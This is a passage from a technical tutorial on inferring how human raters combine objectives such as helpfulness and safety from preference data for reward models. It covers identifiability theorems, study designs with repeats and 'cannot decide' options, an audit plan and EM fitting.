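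Pairs are also enough if each person answers many of them. If the feature differences in those pairs span the whole feature space, the analyst can solve for that person's weights directly, as for Ana. The number of different pairs needed per person grows with the number of features, so this is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features.

One experiment tested the three-way format on simulated raters with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice between phrases. The researchers fitted several models to the choices and used the best one for each type. For the opposite types, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with binary choices to 58.4% for both with three-way choices. For the remaining type, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on data labelled with the true types reached 71% to 77%. The direction of the gains fits the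 theory, but a choice from three options also carries more information than a choice from two, so some improvement was likely anyway.

Binary comparisons can be enough to learn diverse preferences if the analyst can rule out opposite weights, although the paper calls them "fundamentally insufficient." For a finite number of types, Li, Zhang and Bing's theorem on logistic mixtures with known scores shows that pairwise comparisons identify the mixture if no two types have exactly opposite weights. Few raters prefer an answer because it is less accurate, but opposite preferences are more plausible for features such as length, formality or political slant.

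### Why the theorems don't conflict

| Result | Answers | Unknown | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Xia | Pairs, any number of items | Scores and shares of two components | Some mixtures are unrecoverable |
| Zhang and colleagues | All pairs among five or more shared items | Scores and shares of two components | Almost all mixtures are recoverable |
| Zhao and colleagues | Full rankings of $m$ items | Scores and shares of $k$ components | Some mixtures are unrecoverable if $m \le 2k-1$ |
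| Chidambaram and colleagues | One binary choice per person | Any distribution of weights on known features | Not identifiable |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, restating Fox and colleagues | One choice among three or more per person | Any distribution meeting the conditions | Identifiable |

Zhao and Xia ask whether every two-component mixture is recoverable, so one counterexample is enough for a negative answer. Zhang and colleagues allow a measure-zero set of exceptions, which includes the mixtures in which every pairwise preference probability is 50%.

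The exceptions are rare with two components, which would have exactly opposite weights only by coincidence, but they are no longer rare when raters can have any weights. For example, if weights on boldness have a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, we could remove a few raters with weights near 1 and equally many with the opposite weights, and replace them with equal numbers near 3 and near −3. The removed raters and their replacements both split 50–50 on every pair, so no choice probability changes. The same exchange is possible for any smooth distribution that includes both signs.

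The theorems also link verdicts in different ways. Zhang and colleagues don't need to know who gave each verdict, but they need many verdicts on the same few items to determine each pair's probability. A ranking supplies several verdicts that all come from one component. In the binary case of Chidambaram and colleagues, the features link different items, but verdicts by the same person are not linked.

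### Adding generated answers to the rankings

Li and colleagues built MoPLEx to recover more components than short rankings seem to allow. If raters ranked $m$ answers to a prompt, the base language model writes more answers until there are $m'$. MoPLEx places the new answers below all the originals, in no particular order, and fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models to the longer rankings. The fit alternates between estimating which component produced each ranking and updating the components. To save computation, MoPLEx scores only a few answers exactly and approximates the rest from gradients.

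Nobody ranked the generated answers, so the researchers checked the assumption that they belong at the bottom by scoring them with a model trained on each criterion. Over 81% scored below the original answers, and none came in the top two. By these scores, which may contain errors, the assumption was wrong for up to 19% of the generated answers.

Even if the rule that places generated answers last were always right, it couldn't make an unidentifiable mixture identifiable. The rule extends every ranking in the same way, so two mixtures that give the same probabilities for the original rankings also give the same probabilities for the extended ones. The added answers can still help a fit in practice because they favour components that score the base model's typical output poorly, but that preference comes from the analyst's assumption.

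Li and colleagues state a theorem that longer rankings restore identifiability if there are at least $k$ generated answers, raters order at least two answers, and the generated answers have different scores within each component. The theorem concerns data in which any answer, generated or not, can rank first, but under the rule a generated answer never does. The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose three generated answers have values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 in every component, and two original answers share the remaining 0.50. In one mixture, the first original answer has a value of 0.15 or 0.35, each with a share of 50%. In another, its value is 0.05, 0.25 or 0.45, with shares of 11.8%, 76.4% and 11.8%. Every ordered top two has the same probability in both mixtures. The proof needs scores that differ between components, but the condition only requires them to differ within each component.

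The experiments used two datasets, UltraFeedback and PERSONA. Each UltraFeedback prompt has four answers, ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and the researchers kept cases where these rankings differed. They took pairwise choices by twelve demographic profiles from PERSONA. The table gives the percentage of rankings assigned to the right component and the percentage of answer pairs ordered correctly.

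| Method | UltraFeedback: component | UltraFeedback: order | PERSONA: component | PERSONA: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 76.4 |
| Best mixture of Bradley-Terry models | 27.2 | 60.6 | 19.6 | 53.2 |
| Best single model | none | 63.3 | none | 57.7 |

Most of MoPLEx's lead on UltraFeedback doesn't depend on the generated answers. Without them, it still ordered 70.7% of pairs correctly, and the standard deviations across three runs were nearly 3 points. On truthfulness, the best single model beat MoPLEx, 74.5% to 70.5%. The generated answers seem to have mattered more on PERSONA, where accuracy rose from 59.6% with 12 answers per ranking to 76.4% with 26.

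The 57.1% for PERSONA must depend partly on information about the profile in the prompts or answers. If twelve equally common profiles all judged the same kinds of pairs, a single binary verdict could identify at most one profile for each of its two values, so no method could exceed 2/12, or 16.7%, from the verdict alone. Information in the prompts or answers can be useful for personalising a chatbot, but using it isn't evidence that the method found hidden preferences in the choices.

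A test on artificial data has a related problem, because it measured how well verdicts were assigned to components, which is harder than estimating the components' shares. Each answer was a list of integers, and each component ranked answers by one position in the list, so the data followed a selection model without mistakes. With three or four components, assignments from pairwise data were no better than chance, even with 100,000 verdicts, while longer rankings did much better. If the integers are independent and never tie, even someone who knew the mixture exactly could assign only about 58% of pairwise verdicts correctly with three components and 47% with four. An analyst who knew that each component used one of the integers could still recover the shares from pairs, as with any known scores.

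### Objectives or types of rater?

The components in UltraFeedback are criteria and those in PERSONA are kinds of people, but the same algorithm fits both, and we can't distinguish the two from anonymous verdicts. A component could also be a group of raters rather than a single objective or a switch. These raters might all add up helpfulness and safety, but with different weights from everyone else. The component's share would then measure the size of the group, not how often safety decides.

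Knowing who gave each answer helps only if the model allows both for differences between raters and for one rater switching objectives between questions. Chidambaram and colleagues assign a component to each person by multiplying the probabilities of all that person's answers. In one of their tests, simulated people from four countries each answered 32 questions. This suits the method because each person's country stays the same throughout. If every rater were like Dan, the raters would all look alike over 32 questions. The method would tend to find a single type that compromises between helpfulness and safety, and would miss the switching.

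In the four-answer example, the way raters select objectives determines which questions can separate the two mixtures. If raters have fixed types, asking each one to compare A with B and then C with D is enough, because each rater's two verdicts go in the same direction in one mixture and in opposite directions in the other. If raters pick a new objective for each pair, the two verdicts are independent in both mixtures, so knowing who gave them adds no information. Asking a rater to rank all four answers would still separate the mixtures, provided the rater uses one objective for the whole ranking.

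Richer questions can make up for not knowing who gave each answer. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* considers two people who both answer every question, but the analyst doesn't know which answer is whose. Each person adds up an option's values on known criteria, and the value function for each criterion is increasing and piecewise linear, with known breakpoints. A matching question might ask what price would make an electric car with a range of 400 km as attractive as one with a range of 200 km that costs €30,000. In the paper's example, the two answers are €34,000 and €43,000.

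The answers to a question within one segment give two rates of exchange, but not which person has which rate. A question that crosses a breakpoint shows which rates belong to the same person. Suppose an extra 100 km is worth €1,000 to one person and €3,000 to the other, and the next 100 km is worth €2,000 to one and €4,000 to the other. If the person with the lower first value also has the lower second value, the answers for the full 200 km are €3,000 and €7,000. Otherwise, both people answer €5,000. The paper proves that a finite number of such questions always identifies both value functions, though not which person has which function.

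The result depends on exact, truthful answers and on knowing that each pair of answers contains one from each person. A pool of forced choices between chatbot responses meets neither condition. The method also assumes that both people judge by a weighted sum of the criteria, so it can separate two sets of weights but can't test whether either person selects which criterion to compare.

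## Collecting answers that reveal the objective

An analyst who is still planning a study can remove many of these ambiguities by changing what raters see or what they are asked. Choosing the pairs carefully takes the least extra effort, because raters still give one verdict per pair. Repeated questions and questions about single objectives take more of the raters' time. A "cannot decide" button is easy to add, but the analyst then needs to model when raters press it.

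### Choosing the pairs

An analyst usually has to edit an answer to get a pair that differs in only one objective. For example, deleting the warning about the power from the wall-socket answer changes its safety and, ideally, little else. If the gaps run from small to large, the slope and plateau of the resulting curve separate share from sensitivity under fixed selection, provided that the edits change only the intended objective and that raters choose at random with equal probability when their chosen objective is tied. Deleting a warning also shortens the answer, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* showed how much length can matter, so the analyst should replace the warning with a harmless sentence of the same length.

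Conflict pairs allow a test that doesn't require knowing the sensitivities or the exact shape of σ. Under fixed selection, each objective adds its own term to the choice probability, so a larger helpfulness gap raises the probability by the same amount whatever the safety gap is. Four kinds of pair are enough to check this. The table gives the chance of choosing the more helpful answer for three raters whose sensitivities, where they have any, are 1.

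| Rater | 1 more helpful, 1 less safe | 6 more helpful, 1 less safe | 1 more helpful, 8 less safe | 6 more helpful, 8 less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed selection, shares 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.512 | 0.698 |
| Pair-dependent selection, same base shares, λ = 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.973 | 0.048 | 0.461 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.599 | 0.980 | 0.154 | 0.858 |

For the fixed selector, the larger helpfulness gap adds 18.7 percentage points whether the safety gap is small or large. For the weighted-sum rater, it adds 38 points when the safety gap is small and 70 when it is large. About 40 answers to each kind of pair would usually be enough to detect that difference.

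The pair-dependent selector nearly passes the same test, with increases of 38 and 41 points, but fails another. Under fixed selection, widening the helpfulness gap can add at most half of $\pi_{help}$, and widening the safety gap can subtract at most half of $\pi_{safe}$. Measured from the first column, the two effects can total at most 50 points. They total 27 points for the fixed selector and 92 for the pair-dependent one. Neither test rules out selection that depends freely on the pair, since that model can fit anything a weighted-sum rater does.

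### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose 70% of verdicts on some pair favour the first answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what this figure leaves open when nobody knows who gave which verdict. In their model each rater has a stable type, and may prefer the first answer (coded +1), prefer the second (−1) or have no preference either way (0). A forced choice turns each 0 into a fair coin toss. Three numbers describe the raters' response to the pair:

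- $\mu$, the average response;
- $\tau$, the variance between raters of their own average responses, which measures lasting disagreement;
- $\alpha$, the chance of having no preference.

Anonymous forced verdicts reveal $\mu$, because the first answer wins with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. The theorem states that they reveal nothing more. Every combination that satisfies

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

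is possible and produces the same verdicts. The limits exist because a rater who has no preference with probability $a$ can lean at most $1-a$ towards either side.

If 70% of verdicts favour the first answer, $\mu$ is 0.4. The raters may all be alike, each choosing the first answer 70% of the time ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$). Alternatively, 70% of them may always choose it and the rest never ($\tau = 0.84$, $\alpha = 0$). Or 40% may always choose it while the other 60% have no preference and choose either answer with equal probability ($\tau = 0.24$, $\alpha = 0.6$). A developer might average the verdicts in the first case, personalise the chatbot in the second and rewrite the question in the third, but the data are the same in all three.

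Repeats determine $\tau$. If the same rater judges the pair twice, independently, the two verdicts have covariance

$$\tau = \mathrm{Cov}(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}) = E[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}] - \mu^2.$$

The reason is that, for a given rater with average response $m$, the product of two independent verdicts averages $m^2$. An equivalent and perhaps handier test compares disagreement rates. Two verdicts from different raters differ more often than two from the same rater, by $\tau/2$. In the 70% example, verdicts from different raters differ 42% of the time. If two verdicts from the same rater also differ 42% of the time, the raters are all alike.

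The value of $\tau$ shows whether raters differ, but not whether they select or add. It is 0 for a workforce of Dans, who all switch objectives in the same proportions, and for a workforce of Anas, who all add with the same weights. A positive $\tau$ could come from raters who each stick to one objective or from raters who add with different weights. The analyst still needs the conflict pairs to distinguish selection from addition.

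The independence assumption can also easily fail. If a quarter of raters remember their first verdict and repeat it, a group of identical raters with $\mu = 0.4$ shows a covariance of 0.21, which looks like substantial lasting disagreement. A rater like Dan might also keep the same objective for several questions in a row. Putting days between the repeats would help with both problems. An analyst who trusts the scores could also repeat the question with a different pair that has the same score differences. Comparing immediate with delayed repeats would give some idea of how long a rater stays with an objective.

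Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right decision about a pair if $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each at least some margin from the thresholds that separate the possible responses. For one pair, with a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires 15,320 repeated pairs of verdicts, 61,280 single verdicts and 958 verdicts with a "no preference" option. These bounds are very conservative. When $\mu$ is 0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.24, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% margin of error of 0.1 for $\tau$ with about 530 repeated pairs and 530 single verdicts. The paper's experiments use data simulated from the model, so they don't test whether real raters have stable types or answer independently.

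*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion about utilities. It extends to any continuous choice model the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues about rankings by average utility. It also proves that no M-estimator, a class that includes maximum likelihood, can consistently estimate from such data how much the utility difference between two answers varies across annotators. Two answers from one annotator make an approximate estimate possible:

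$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

Here $J_1$ is the chance that an annotator prefers a given answer on both of two occasions, $J_2$ is the chance of preferring it on the first occasion only, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average utility difference. The sum $J_1 + J_2$ is the chance of preferring that answer on a single occasion, so the numerator is the variance of annotators' choice probabilities. This variance is a quarter of $\tau$ because verdicts here count as 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1. The denominator converts the variance into units of utility, which is accurate only when utilities vary little. If 70% of raters always go by helpfulness and 30% always by safety, on a pair whose utility difference is 2 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, the formula gives 2.66, while the true variance is 3.36.

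Annotators don't have to see the same pair twice. The method trains a model on each annotator's answers to two different questions, then uses it to predict the answers a repeated pair would get. This saves effort and avoids the memory problem, but the predictions may be poor if the training data contain nothing close to a repeat.

In a simulation with three equally common types, standard training favoured a compromise response, although the two responses on either side of it had a higher average utility. Correcting for the estimated variance moved the result towards those two. A full set of labels from every type also made it possible for the paper to train on text. It simulated three types with different tastes in length and used only verdicts on which all three agreed. The reward model's agreement with the true average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. These methods don't help with Dan,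 because his second answer may come from a different objective than his first.

### Asking about one objective at a time

The analyst can ask raters which answer is safer instead of inferring what they think about safety. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* made an early case for this in 2020. It argues that people fall back on simple heuristics when a question is complicated, so separate, simpler questions should produce richer and more accurate feedback. It doesn't test whether the feedback is more accurate.

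Separate judgments remove the need for known scores. Let $p_k$ be the proportion of raters who prefer the first answer when asked only about objective $k$. If the overall verdicts come from fixed selection, and raters judge each objective as they would when asked about it alone, the overall probability is $P = \sum_k \pi_k p_k$, as before. Under a weighted sum, the log-odds add up instead:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta_k} \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

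The analyst can fit both equations and see which holds. Suppose raters asked about helpfulness prefer A 88% of the time in each of two pairs, while raters asked about safety prefer A 12% of the time in the first pair and 2% in the second. If raters asked for an overall verdict prefer A 65% and 62% of the time, respectively, both equations fit. On a third pair, where the helpfulness and safety figures are 98% and 12%, fixed selection predicts an overall figure of 72% and the weighted sum predicts 80%. A few hundred overall verdicts on that pair would usually distinguish the equations, if the single-objective figures are accurate.

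The weighted-sum equation gives $w_k/\beta_k$, so computing the weight in score units still requires scores. But the shares can be computed without scores, and they are often what an auditor wants.

In the paper's driving study, 50 people compared five self-driving policies overall and on five criteria, such as predictability and collision risk. They also rated the importance of each criterion, and the average ratings, scaled to add up to 1, ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22. The overall favourite also won under all nine sets of linear weights the researchers tried. The researchers then used the judgments on each criterion to design two policies that switch at random between the original five, each aimed at a different set of acceptable scores. In a second study with 41 people, 66% preferred one of these mixtures to the favourite, but 71% preferred the favourite to the other mixture. The judgments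 on each criterion therefore provided information that the overall comparisons did not, but whether it helped depended on which scores the researchers chose as acceptable.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, go further and never ask for an overall verdict. They train a separate reward model on each teacher's comparisons, then train a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. The user picks a policy from the set. On four simulated control tasks, two simpler methods that merged the conflicting feedback into one reward made little progress. A stronger method pooled the feedback but kept several reward components. LEMUR clearly beat it on only one task by the standard measure of how much of the range of good trade-offs a set of policies covers.

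Most of the teachers were programs, each with its own weights over several reward components. A LEMUR reward model therefore represents one teacher's trade-off, which may mix objectives. In a small test with people, the researchers were the teachers. One was told to prefer fast running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement, and each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. This suggests that people can answer single-objective questions quickly, at least if they know the task. The approach leaves the weights to whoever picks the policy, so it can't describe how a rater who sees both objectives would choose.

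A serious objection to all such questions is that they may change the judgments they are meant to explain. A rater who has just answered a question about safety has safety in mind. Suppose this lowers Dan's helpfulness share from 0.7 to 0.5. He would then choose the fuller answer about the wall socket 45% of the time instead of 62%, and the analyst would recover these altered shares rather than his original ones. If raters give the overall verdict first, it can influence their answers about each objective, as with the halo effect among clinicians. Raters who must judge safety alone may also read more carefully than when they weigh several objectives, which would make the estimate of $\beta_{safe}$ too high.

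The studies here don't measure how large these effects are, but an analyst can, by comparing the overall verdicts of raters who give only those with the verdicts of raters who answer the separate questions first. If Dan's shift were typical, about 130 overall verdicts per group on the socket pair would usually be enough to detect it. A shift of 5 percentage points would take about 1,600 per group. Using different people for the separate questions avoids the order effects, but the analyst can then no longer link one rater's overall verdict to her views on each objective, and it doesn't solve the problem of closer reading.

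### Asking which objective decided

If raters could accurately report which objective decided each verdict, fixed selection would be easy to fit. We could estimate the share $\pi_k$ as the proportion of verdicts with label $k$, and $\beta_k$ with an ordinary logistic regression on those verdicts. With 400 accurate labels, the standard error of Dan's helpfulness share would be 0.023, regardless of which pairs he compared.

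Wu's participants sincerely explained choices they hadn't made, so raters' labels may not name the objective they actually used. An analyst who has scores can check this on conflict pairs with gaps of only half a point. When Dan goes by safety on such a pair, he picks the answer with the higher safety score only 62% of the time, because the difference is hard to see. If his labels are accurate, the verdicts he labels "safety" should favour the safer answer at about that rate. A rater who chooses first and then looks for a reason will name an objective on which the chosen answer does better, so the rate will be close to 100%.

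The menu should also include "I weighed several things", for raters like Ana. Even then, the labels are better as a check on shares estimated from choices than as a substitute for them.

### Letting raters decline to choose

A "no preference" button measures $\alpha$ directly, as the proportion of raters who press it. Saravanan and colleagues show that it also gives $\mu$, as the proportion who prefer the first answer minus the proportion who prefer the second. The button doesn't give $\tau$, so estimating all three requires both the button and the repeats.

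People may decline to choose because they don't care or because they care about both sides. How often they decline as the stakes rise can indicate how they decide. The table gives the chance that a rater declines when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer by the same amount. The raters who add the two objectives together weight them equally, and all three raters find it equally tempting to call a tie.

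| Rater | Both gaps 1 | Both gaps 4 | Both gaps 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds, and declines when the totals are close | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Adds, and also declines when the objectives conflict | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Selects one objective, and declines when the gap on it is small | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The selecting rater finds the pair easier as the gaps grow, because she considers only one of them. This test works only if raters decline for the reasons in the table. A rater who declines to save effort might look like the rater in the first row.

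The second row is the model of Drago and colleagues, with the verdicts "equivalent" and "incomparable" merged. Their theorem assumes that the analyst knows $k$ features of each option and that the utility on each objective is an unknown linear function of those features. The pairs must include at least $k(k+1)/2$ suitably varied feature differences. At least one difference must also appear at two sizes, so that the analyst can separate a general leaning towards "incomparable" from a response to conflict. Five features would require 15 differences, and a reward model with 4,096 features would require over 8 million.

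With such data, the four verdicts determine the total utility, which is the sum over objectives. What else they determine depends on the number of objectives:

- With two, the analyst can recover each objective's utility except for which is which and how strongly they conflict.
- With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well, even if the analyst knows the scale of the conflict.

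The scale is uncertain because a mild response to a large conflict can look the same as a strong response to a small one. For example, utility differences of 1.4 and −1.2 for one rater give the same four probabilities as 2.7 and −2.5 for another who is half as sensitive to conflict. Both pairs add up to 0.2.

With three objectives, the verdicts depend only on the sum of the differences and their spread. Differences of (3, 0, 0) mean that the first option wins on one objective and ties on the other two, while (−1, 2, 2) means that it loses on one and wins on two, yet both have the same sum and spread. Applying the rotation that turns the first set of differences into the second to every comparison in the dataset gives a different set of objectives that fits perfectly, as does any rotation in a continuous family.

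This matters for the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without losing on another. To avoid overstating the conflict between objectives, an analyst can deliberately assume a high sensitivity to that conflict, which shrinks the learned objectives towards their average. Suppose they have shrunk by half. A developer who asks for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then gets the policy that is best for 0.7 and 0.3, or for 0.3 and 0.7 if the labels are the wrong way round. With two objectives, every policy found by maximising a weighted sum of the learned objectives with positive weights is on the true front, but the search can miss the ends of the front. With three, Drago and colleagues guarantee this only for weights fairly close to equal, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but not 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Even then, the developer won't know which trade-off the policy represents. The policy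 that maximises the unweighted total of the objectives is on the true front in every case.

An analyst who knows the scores doesn't face this ambiguity. If each objective's utility is $w_k$ times its score, the total utility is $\sum_k w_k d_k$, and its coefficients are the weights. "Incomparable" verdicts then add information about how the rater responds to conflict. But the theorem assumes a rater who adds the objectives' utilities, so it gives no guarantee for Dan.

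Flanigan and Si examine what happens when undecided people have to answer anyway. In their model, a person tallies the evidence for each option separately. If the total is small, she is indifferent. If the total is large but the two sides are nearly balanced, she is in conflict. Suppose she needs a net difference of at least a quarter of the total to decide. With Ana's weights, the email pair has 3 points of evidence for the refusal and 2 against. The net difference of 1 is less than a quarter of the total, which is 1.25, so she is in conflict. The painkiller pair, with 4 points against 1, is an easy decision.

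The transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews were coded, partly by a language model, for signs of indecision such as hedging and arguing back and forth. Eighteen interviews had at least one sign, and 8 had signs on at least two of the three cases. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers probably produce less indecision.

They then simulated people choosing between candidates with five features, using 40 sets of true weights. The learner always assumed that answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, but undecided people chose in one of three ways that the learner didn't model. The table gives losses as shares of the utility at stake, for typical decisions and for the worst possible one.

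| How undecided people choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The weights were affected more than the typical decision, with a total error between 14% and 24% of the largest possible. For people who went by the most important feature, the learner overestimated the top weight by 0.13 on average (all the weights add up to 1). These people resemble the kidney participants who fell back on one feature when weighing gave no answer. So a fit can lead to good choices on most pairs and still give a poor estimate of how much each objective counts.

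Letting people report indecision also reduced the number of questions needed. With moderately high thresholds for indifference and conflict, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers, even though the forced answers followed the learner's model exactly, and 0.34 when undecided answers were discarded. One general "cannot decide" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict, and the learner could estimate the thresholds along the way without learning much more slowly. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything, and that result rests on the generous assumption that people resolve their indecision by well-behaved noise.

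The email pair shows where the saving comes from. If the rater has to choose and picks the refusal, we learn only that $w_{safe}/w_{help}$ is above 2/3, as before. If the rater reports a conflict instead, then with the threshold of a quarter, we learn that the ratio is between 0.4 and 1.11.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real raters. Flanigan and Si point out that people may overuse the button to avoid effort, and that the gains may be smaller when the questions come in random order instead of being chosen by the learner. Their simulated people also add up the evidence. A rater who looks at one objective at a time would seldom notice a conflict, and her reports of indecision would mean something else.

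### Priorities about the whole pattern of answers

Comparisons of single cases can miss priorities such as wanting jokes about either every politician or none. Flanigan and Si explain this by representing each priority as a ranking of complete decision rules. Someone who judges one case therefore has to imagine what the rule does in the others.

Suppose a rule assigns two identical goods, one at a time, to Maria or Tom, and a rater wants each of them to get one. The rater should favour giving Maria the first good if Tom will get the second, and oppose it if Maria will get both. These two possibilities are equally strong, so they cancel, and the answer reveals nothing about the rater's wish for an even split. The paper's theorem covers any choice model in which probabilities depend on the net evidence, and any symmetrical way of summarising over the possible rules. The weight on such a priority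 could therefore be anything from zero to just under one.

Suppose Maria belongs to the rater's family, and the rater puts 90% of her weight on an even split and 10% on favouring family. The rater's answers match those of someone who cares only about family, so a learner who takes them at face value gives both goods to Maria. That rule scores 0.10 on a scale where the rater's best rule scores 0.95 and the worst scores 0.

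If the cancellation is imperfect, the answers mislead in another way. A rater who wants Maria to have slightly more than half of the goods will lean towards Maria each time, and those answers perfectly fit someone who wants Maria to have everything.

Comparisons can reveal a priority that cancels completely only if raters compare larger things, such as two complete allocations or two chatbots' answers to the same 20 questions. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in words how the rule should behave, translating their descriptions into utility functions, and using those functions to interpret later comparisons. They haven't tested this, and the translation could introduce errors, but an analyst who asks would at least learn that the priority exists.

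### A design for two objectives

Suppose an auditor wants to know how raters use helpfulness and safety, each scored from 0 to 10, and can collect up to 2,400 answers. The raters are all like Dan under fixed selection, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and sensitivities of 1, but the auditor doesn't know this.

| Task | Kinds of pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced overall verdicts, one objective differs | Gaps of 2 and 8 on each objective | 800 |
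| Forced overall verdicts, objectives conflict | The four kinds in the first table of this section | 800 |
| Repeats | 100 of the pairs that are 6 more helpful and 8 less safe | 200 |
| Separate questions, other raters | "Which is more helpful?" and "Which is safer?", gap of 2 | 400 |
| Overall verdicts with a "cannot decide" button, other raters | Equal and opposite gaps of 1 and of 8 | 200 |

The auditor starts with the conflict pairs. A larger helpfulness gap should add about 19 points at both levels of safety, which is evidence against a weighted sum. The changes stay well within the 50-point limit, so they don't rule out fixed selection.

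Fitting that model to the 1,600 forced verdicts estimates the helpfulness share with a standard error of about 0.024. The standard errors of the sensitivities are 0.16 for helpfulness and 0.37 for safety. The safety figure is much larger because Dan seldom goes by safety. If raters judge safety equally well when asked about it alone, adding 200 answers to each of the separate questions reduces the standard errors to 0.09 for helpfulness sensitivity, 0.10 for safety sensitivity and 0.019 for the share. If the sensitivities from the two sources clearly differ, the auditor should report the estimates from the overall verdicts and accept their larger standard errors.

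For the repeats, the original rater judges each of the 100 pairs again after a few days, and a second rater judges it once. The auditor takes the rate at which the two raters disagree and subtracts the rate at which the original rater disagrees with herself. If every rater is like Dan, the expected difference is zero, with a standard error of 6.5 points. If 70% of raters always went by helpfulness and 30% always by safety, the expected difference would be about 42 points.

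Finally, if raters select, the "cannot decide" rate should fall steeply between gaps of 1 and 8. If it rises instead, raters probably see both objectives and can't reconcile them. The auditor should then doubt the forced verdicts on those pairs, even if fixed selection fits them well.

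## Fitting the model, checking it and reporting the weights

The auditor now has 1,600 forced verdicts and, for every pair, a score difference on each objective. If the raters add the objectives together, a logistic regression on the score differences gives the weights. If they select one objective for each verdict, the auditor has to infer which one they used, because nobody recorded it, along with the shares and sensitivities. The usual method is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing which objective decided each verdict from the current estimates and updating the estimates from those guesses.

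### One update by hand

Let $y_n$ be +1 if verdict $n$ favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. Under fixed selection, the log-likelihood of $N$ verdicts is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \beta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma(\beta_k y_n d_{nk}).$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior probability that objective $k$ produced verdict $n$:

$$r_{nk} = \frac{\pi_k\, \sigma(\beta_k y_n d_{nk})}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \sigma(\beta_j y_n d_{nj})}.$$

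The second step treats these probabilities as fractional labels. The new share of each objective is its average label, and the new sensitivity comes from a logistic regression on that objective alone, without an intercept, in which verdict $n$ counts $r_{nk}$ times:

$$\pi_k \leftarrow \frac1N \sum_n r_{nk}, \qquad \beta_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_n r_{nk} \log \sigma(\beta\, y_n d_{nk}).$$

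For the wall-socket pair, $d = (2, -4)$. Suppose that 62 of 100 verdicts favour A and that the fit starts with equal shares and sensitivities of 1. The probability that helpfulness decided a verdict is then 0.881/(0.881 + 0.018) = 0.980 if the verdict favours A, and 0.119/(0.119 + 0.982) = 0.108 if it favours B.

| | 62 verdicts for A | 38 verdicts for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number decided by helpfulness | 60.8 | 4.1 | 64.9 |
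| Expected number decided by safety | 1.2 | 33.9 | 35.1 |

The new helpfulness share is 64.9%. If the analyst knows that the sensitivities are 1 and updates only the share, the next two values are 68.3% and 69.3%. The updates then converge to 69.8%, the same value the formula for known sensitivities gives.

If the sensitivities are unknown, EM updates them too. Verdicts assigned to helpfulness favour A by 60.8 to 4.1, so the new $\beta_{help}$ is log(60.8/4.1)/2 = 1.35. Those assigned to safety favour B by 33.9 to 1.2, so the new $\beta_{safe}$ is log(33.9/1.2)/4 = 0.83. With these values the model predicts exactly 62% for A, and further updates change nothing. But starting from a helpfulness share of 90% instead of 50% leads to a share of 82%, with $\beta_{help}$ = 0.57 and $\beta_{safe}$ = 1.22, which also predicts exactly 62%. One kind of pair can't determine three unknowns, so EM returns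 one of many perfect fits, depending on where it started, and nothing in its output shows that there are others.

Here $r_{nk}$ applies to a single verdict. Nguyen and colleagues use the same rule but carry the posterior from one answer to the next, so in their system it would converge to certainty that Dan cares about only one objective. If each rater has a fixed type, the analyst should multiply the probabilities of all that rater's verdicts before applying Bayes' rule.

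Pair-dependent selection needs a further step, because $a_k$ and λ have no closed-form update. *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic Mixture of Experts* avoids an inner optimisation by replacing each log-likelihood term with a quadratic that never lies above it and touches it at the current estimate. Maximising the quadratic can't lower the likelihood. With two options, the quadratic's curvature is set by the maximum slope of σ, which is 1/4. In the example, $\beta_{help}$ moves from 1 to 1.11 instead of 1.35, so the method needs more steps, but each one takes little computation.

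### Starting points, labels and priors

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local optimum. The analyst should run it from several dozen random starting points, keep the best fit, and compare it with the others. If fits with almost the same likelihood have very different shares, the data don't determine the shares. Every starting share should be above zero, because an objective that starts at zero gets none of the verdicts in the first step and stays at zero.

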